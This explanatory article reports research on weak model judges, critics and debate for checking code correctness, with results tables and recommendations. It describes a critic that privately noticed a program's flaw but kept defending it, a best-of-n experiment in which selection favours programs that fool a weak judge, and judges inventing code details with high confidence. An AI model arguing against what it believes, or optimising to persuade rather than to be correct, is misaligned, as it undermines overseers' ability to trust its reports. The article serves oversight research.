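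The reviewers also received organised but unchecked notes on what might be missing. For the `isnull` patch, the notes mentioned that the comparison could behave oddly for 0 and 1, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected the patch. But it also rejected about three-quarters of the good patches when given such notes, so its correct verdict here is weak evidence that it understood the mistake.

These reviewers are old or small models, and stronger ones read code better, but other studies have found similar problems. Guo and colleagues cite *JudgeBench* (2025), in which model judges barely beat chance on hard questions of correctness, and an audit in which judges changed their verdicts when code was rewritten but still did the same thing. Deng and colleagues tested a model without tools and found it similarly unreliable.

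### Adding a critic

Elasky and colleagues used 976 problems from CodeContests+ to test whether a critic helps a weak judge. For each problem, one copy of a model, the proposer, wrote a program. A second copy, the critic, read the program and said whether it thought the program was correct. The two then argued over two rounds, and a weaker model, the judge, gave the verdict. For comparison, the judge also gave verdicts after hearing only the proposer.

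The judge could not run the program, so it had to trace the code by hand, as the critics did in the published debates. Hidden tests determined which verdicts were right.

About 74% of the programs in one pairing were correct, so a judge that endorsed everything would be right 74% of the time. The researchers therefore used a score called *macro-F1*, which penalises this. Let a be the number of correct programs that the judge endorses, b the number of wrong programs it endorses, and c the number of correct programs it rejects. The F1 score for correct programs is

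F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

The F1 score for wrong programs uses the same formula, but swaps correct with wrong and endorsing with rejecting. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The judge that endorses everything scores 0.85 on correct programs and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.42, compared with 1 for a perfect judge.

In one of the three code pairings, Qwen3.5-122B wrote and criticised the programs and Qwen3.5-35B judged them. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 0.140. It made almost no difference in the other two pairings, where macro-F1 rose by 0.014 when gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B and fell by 0.002 when Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3.5-35B. The data are consistent with small gains in those two pairings, but probably not with gains of more than 0.03 to 0.05.

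The 14.0 points also depended on the instructions and the judge. The researchers kept the arguments from the successful pairing and had them judged again with a simpler prompt and with a larger judge:

| Judge and prompt | Proposer alone | Proposer and critic | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
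| Qwen3.5-122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

The gains are calculated from unrounded scores, and the last gain is not statistically significant. Scores without a critic rise from row to row, while scores with one hardly change. With the simpler prompt, 7.3 points is a fairer estimate of what the critic adds for the smaller judge. Using a judge as strong as the critic provides most of the benefit without a critic.

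The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, trace the program independently, and name a concrete failing input before calling a program wrong. These instructions sometimes led the judge to invent a failure. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked. The judge overruled them, claiming that the program would write to position −1 of a list, which in Python means the last element. The line just above the write checks that the position is not −1, so this never happens.

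Simpler instructions lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, though, partly because the model more often gave its verdict in a form the software could not read.

Where the critic helped, it mainly prevented false acceptances. In the successful code pairing with the original prompt, acceptances of wrong programs fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts, while rejections of correct programs stayed at about 3.5%.

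### When a critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct programs from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

The condition on the critic's skill fits the results well. In every pairing, the stronger model was better at judging programs than at writing them, but this did not predict where debate would help. The critic's advantage over the judge mattered instead. In the successful code pairing, the judge scored 0.661 when it saw only the program, while the critic's score, calculated from its published error rates, was about 0.86. In the two unsuccessful code pairings, the critic was at best slightly better than the judge.

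The evidence that the judge must also check claims is less clear. Claude Opus reviewed a sample of correct verdicts and labeled whether the judge had done any checking of its own, but nobody compared these labels with human ones. Qwen3.5-35B had checked in 99% of cases after hearing only the proposer and in 98% after a debate. The figure fell from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B.

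The two judges that checked less also had critics with little useful to add, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It covered only five pairings, two of them on visual puzzles, where debate helped. In the successful code pairing, a judge that copied the critic's opinion would have done about as well as the real one. Copying would have worked because the critic was usually right and was free to agree with the proposer. It would be much riskier with a critic that gains from every rejection.

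Individual cases show better what checking can do. One task gives two numbers, n and s, and asks for a tree with n points. Each point has a subtree, made up of the point itself and everything below it, and the sizes of all the subtrees must add up to s. The smallest possible total comes from hanging every other point directly from the top one. The top point's subtree then has size n and the other n − 1 have size 1, so the total is

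n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

The candidate rejects totals below n, when it should reject any below 2n − 1. For n = 3 and s = 3, it prints "Yes" and a tree whose subtree sizes add up to 5.

Without a critic, the judge retraced the task's three examples and one trivial case, then accepted the program. After the debate, it worked out the correct minimum, tried an input neither side had tested (n = 3, s = 3), and rejected the program.

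In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal credit the critic with pointing out the minimum and giving a failing case. In the full transcript, however, the critic had declared the program correct. It had tried n = 2 and s = 2, an input on which the program fails, but had wrongly expected the answer "Yes". The correct minimum appears only in the critic's reasoning before its next speech, where the critic noticed that the program might be wrong but decided to keep defending it because its instructions said to present its position as correct. The proposer's reply responds to these doubts, so the reasoning had apparently reached the other participants.

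The judge therefore benefited from a specific fact it could check, but the critic's official argument supported the wrong conclusion. A critic that finds its own mistake should be allowed to change sides.

In another debate, the critic was right and the judge failed to check. The candidate ended with these lines:

```python
m = 1
while m < n: m <<= 1    # doubles m
print(4 * m)
```

The critic objected that the program prints 0 when n is 0, although the right answer is 1. The program actually prints 4, because the loop doesn't run and m stays at 1, so the critic was still right that it fails. The judge replied with a table in which the code has a special case for 0 and prints 1. The code has no such special case, and running it once with that input would have settled the dispute, but the judge gave its verdict with a confidence of 0.99.

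Critics can also report failures that don't exist. On the code tasks, they objected to a correct program in 3.0% to 10.7% of debates, often because they had traced it wrongly. In one case, a critic left out a step that updates a counter and concluded that the program returned −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace.

### More argument and more persuasive argument

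In the successful code pairing, letting the two sides answer each other made almost no difference. The judge scored 0.846 after reading only the program and the critic's opening statement, and 0.833 after the full debate. The two verdicts agreed on 96% of problems. Leaving out the later speeches also cut the estimated cost per problem from 5.9 cents to 2.1 cents.

An independent opinion on the program helped the judge more than additional advocacy did, so the benefit did not come simply from having more to read. When a second proposer that wrote and defended its own program replaced the critic, the successful pairing showed no significant gain, and the pairing with Qwen3-4B as judge did worse.

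These experiments used models that had not been trained to win debates. A model trained to win might learn to persuade the judge instead of writing better code. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated this pressure with *best-of-n*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 programs for each question and 50 critiques of each program. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each program was correct. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew n programs and submitted the one the judge rated highest.

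On LiveCodeBench, when the judge saw only the programs, increasing n from 1 to 20 raised the judge's ratings but lowered the share of chosen programs that were correct. The selection had favoured programs that looked right to the judge. Adding a critique reversed the drop in accuracy. Adding a reply from the proposer raised accuracy further, unlike in the other experiment, possibly because these critics were forbidden to concede, which gave the proposer more false objections to correct.

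The LiveCodeBench result comes from only ten questions, and the whole study used 28 across three kinds of task, all chosen because Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved them only some of the time. Selecting the critiques that most lowered the proposer's rating produced small gains in accuracy, but these were not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore useful mainly as a warning about selecting code by a weak judge's opinion.

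One of its cases also shows that persuasive criticism can be wrong. A program used the formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1) for the expected length of a random walk that visits every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. For two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6. When a critique included a calculation that also gave 6, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. With a more persuasive critique, which wrongly gave the answer as 4, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

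The right answer is 5. The walk reaches one end in one step and returns to the centre in another. Let E be the expected number of further steps to the other end. Half the time the walk goes there directly, and otherwise it wastes two steps and starts again:

E = ½ · 1 + ½ · (2 + E), so E = 3

The total is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. The judge correctly ruled that the program is wrong, but it accepted a false calculation. If the formula had given 5, the same critique could have led the judge to reject a correct program.

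### Giving the judge test results

Guo and colleagues also asked how well weak reviewers would do if they had reliable evidence. They showed the six models the results of the benchmark's official tests for each patch. For each model, they used 32 attempts to choose between two ways of presenting the results, then tested the choice on the other 122. The table compares this with the unchecked notes:

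| Reviewer | Notes: defects caught | Notes: good patches rejected | Test results: defects caught | Test results: good patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

When given the official test results, five of the six reviewers caught more defects and rejected fewer good patches. But the same tests determined which patches counted as good, so the reviewers had in effect received the answers. The experiment measured whether they could read a test report and act on it, so it did not show that they could assess code.

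Some models misread even clear test results. Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 47% of the good patches, often quoting the line that showed the tests had passed while claiming that they had failed. Llama-3.1-8B made the same mistake in all five of its votes on one correct PHP patch. The bug report described the failure from before the repair, and the model seems to have confused that with the test result. When a trusted test gives a clear result, software should apply that result directly instead of asking a model to interpret it.

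Without official tests, the researchers had to produce their own evidence. Their procedure stops as soon as one step gives a verdict:

1. It rejects a submission that changes no code.
2. It rejects a patch that causes an error which an automatic check of the program's text can find.
3. A model writes a fail-before test. If the patched code passes, the procedure accepts the patch, and if it fails, the procedure rejects it.
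4. If there is no usable test, Llama-3.1-8B reads the evidence and votes five times. It may answer "uncertain".

On 121 attempts, this procedure caught 76% of the defects but also rejected 66% of the good patches. By the odds calculation used earlier for test suites, a rejection multiplies the odds that a patch is defective by only 0.76 / 0.66, or about 1.15. The procedure gave a verdict on 89% of the patches, and 33% of those verdicts were wrong. Rejecting every patch would have been wrong only 26% of the time, but it would also have rejected all the working code.

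The automatic steps decided 36 cases and sent 85 to the last step, Llama-3.1-8B, which caused 19 of the 21 false rejections. The generated tests were not very reliable either. A patch that failed one was defective 82% of the time, but about 74% of all the patches were defective. A patch that passed was good only 30% of the time. One test checked only part of the required behaviour, so it passed a patch that the official tests rejected. Another checked for more than the bug report described, and even the developers' own repair failed it.

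A reviewer given tools will not necessarily use them. When GPT-4.1 could search the project and run code, it issued fewer than one command per patch on average. On a sample of 40 patches, it reached a verdict on just over half, and 36% of those verdicts were wrong.

### When the judge should abstain

A judge who has no decisive evidence can decline to give a verdict and pass the dispute to someone with more time, skill or information. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of each mistake. Let q be the probability that the candidate is wrong, and suppose that accepting a wrong candidate costs 10 units, rejecting a correct one costs 2, and asking a person costs 1. The expected costs are

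accept: 10q

reject: 2(1 − q)

abstain: 1

The judge should accept if q is below 0.1, reject if it is above 0.5, and abstain in between. If a person's time becomes more expensive, the range for abstaining shrinks. If wrong code could do serious harm, the judge needs to be much surer before accepting.

The rule works only if the judge's estimate of q is reasonable. The judge that invented a special case for n = 0 was 99% confident, so a model's stated confidence is not enough. A better estimate comes from checking how often the judge was right on similar disputes whose answers later became known.

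A judge can also abstain when the decision is easy. In another set of 137 submissions by coding agents, none had changed any code, so a program could reject them all with certainty. GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain" on 126 of them when it saw only the patch, and Llama-3.1-8B accepted 64. Forcing a verdict, however, makes a judge look more decisive without making it more accurate. Reports of a judge's performance should therefore give both the share of disputes it decided and the share of those verdicts that were wrong.

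### What to hand the judge

The critic should turn an objection into something the judge can run whenever possible. For the tree program, the critic can give the input n = 3 and s = 3 and point out that the subtree sizes of the printed tree add up to 5. Anyone can run the program and do the addition, so this dispute needed no long debate or trusted solution. For the Django patch, one line of Python is enough. The critic should also explain where the expected answer comes from, because a critic can find a real failing input but get the calculation wrong, as happened in the random-walk case.

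If the critic can't produce a run, a specific claim is the next best thing. "`deposit` reads the balance before it takes the lock" gives a judge a line and an order of events to check, while "This code may have problems with simultaneous requests" gives almost nothing. Guo and colleagues found that specific information can help even very weak reviewers. They removed a necessary part from each of 15 correct patches. When they told the reviewers what was missing, the share of these defects caught rose from 53% to 100% for GPT-4.1 and from 7% to 100% for Llama-3.1-8B. But every claim in that experiment was true, so it did not test whether the reviewers would reject a false one.

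The judge should therefore compare each claim with the code before weighing the argument. Requiring both sides and the judge to quote the exact lines they rely on would expose some invented details, such as the special case for n = 0. The critic should be free to agree with the proposer or withdraw an objection, since a critic that must always object will produce false alarms.

Elasky and colleagues recommend trying a critic and a judge on a small set of cases with known answers before relying on them regularly. This shows whether the critic is more accurate than the judge working alone. Reading some of the verdicts also shows whether the judge checks what it is told. If the critic has no advantage, the money is better spent on a stronger judge or on better tests.

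A judge who still cannot decide should say what evidence is missing, for example, "I would accept this if `isnull=1` raises an error." The next person then knows exactly what to run, instead of having to start again from a verdict of "uncertain".
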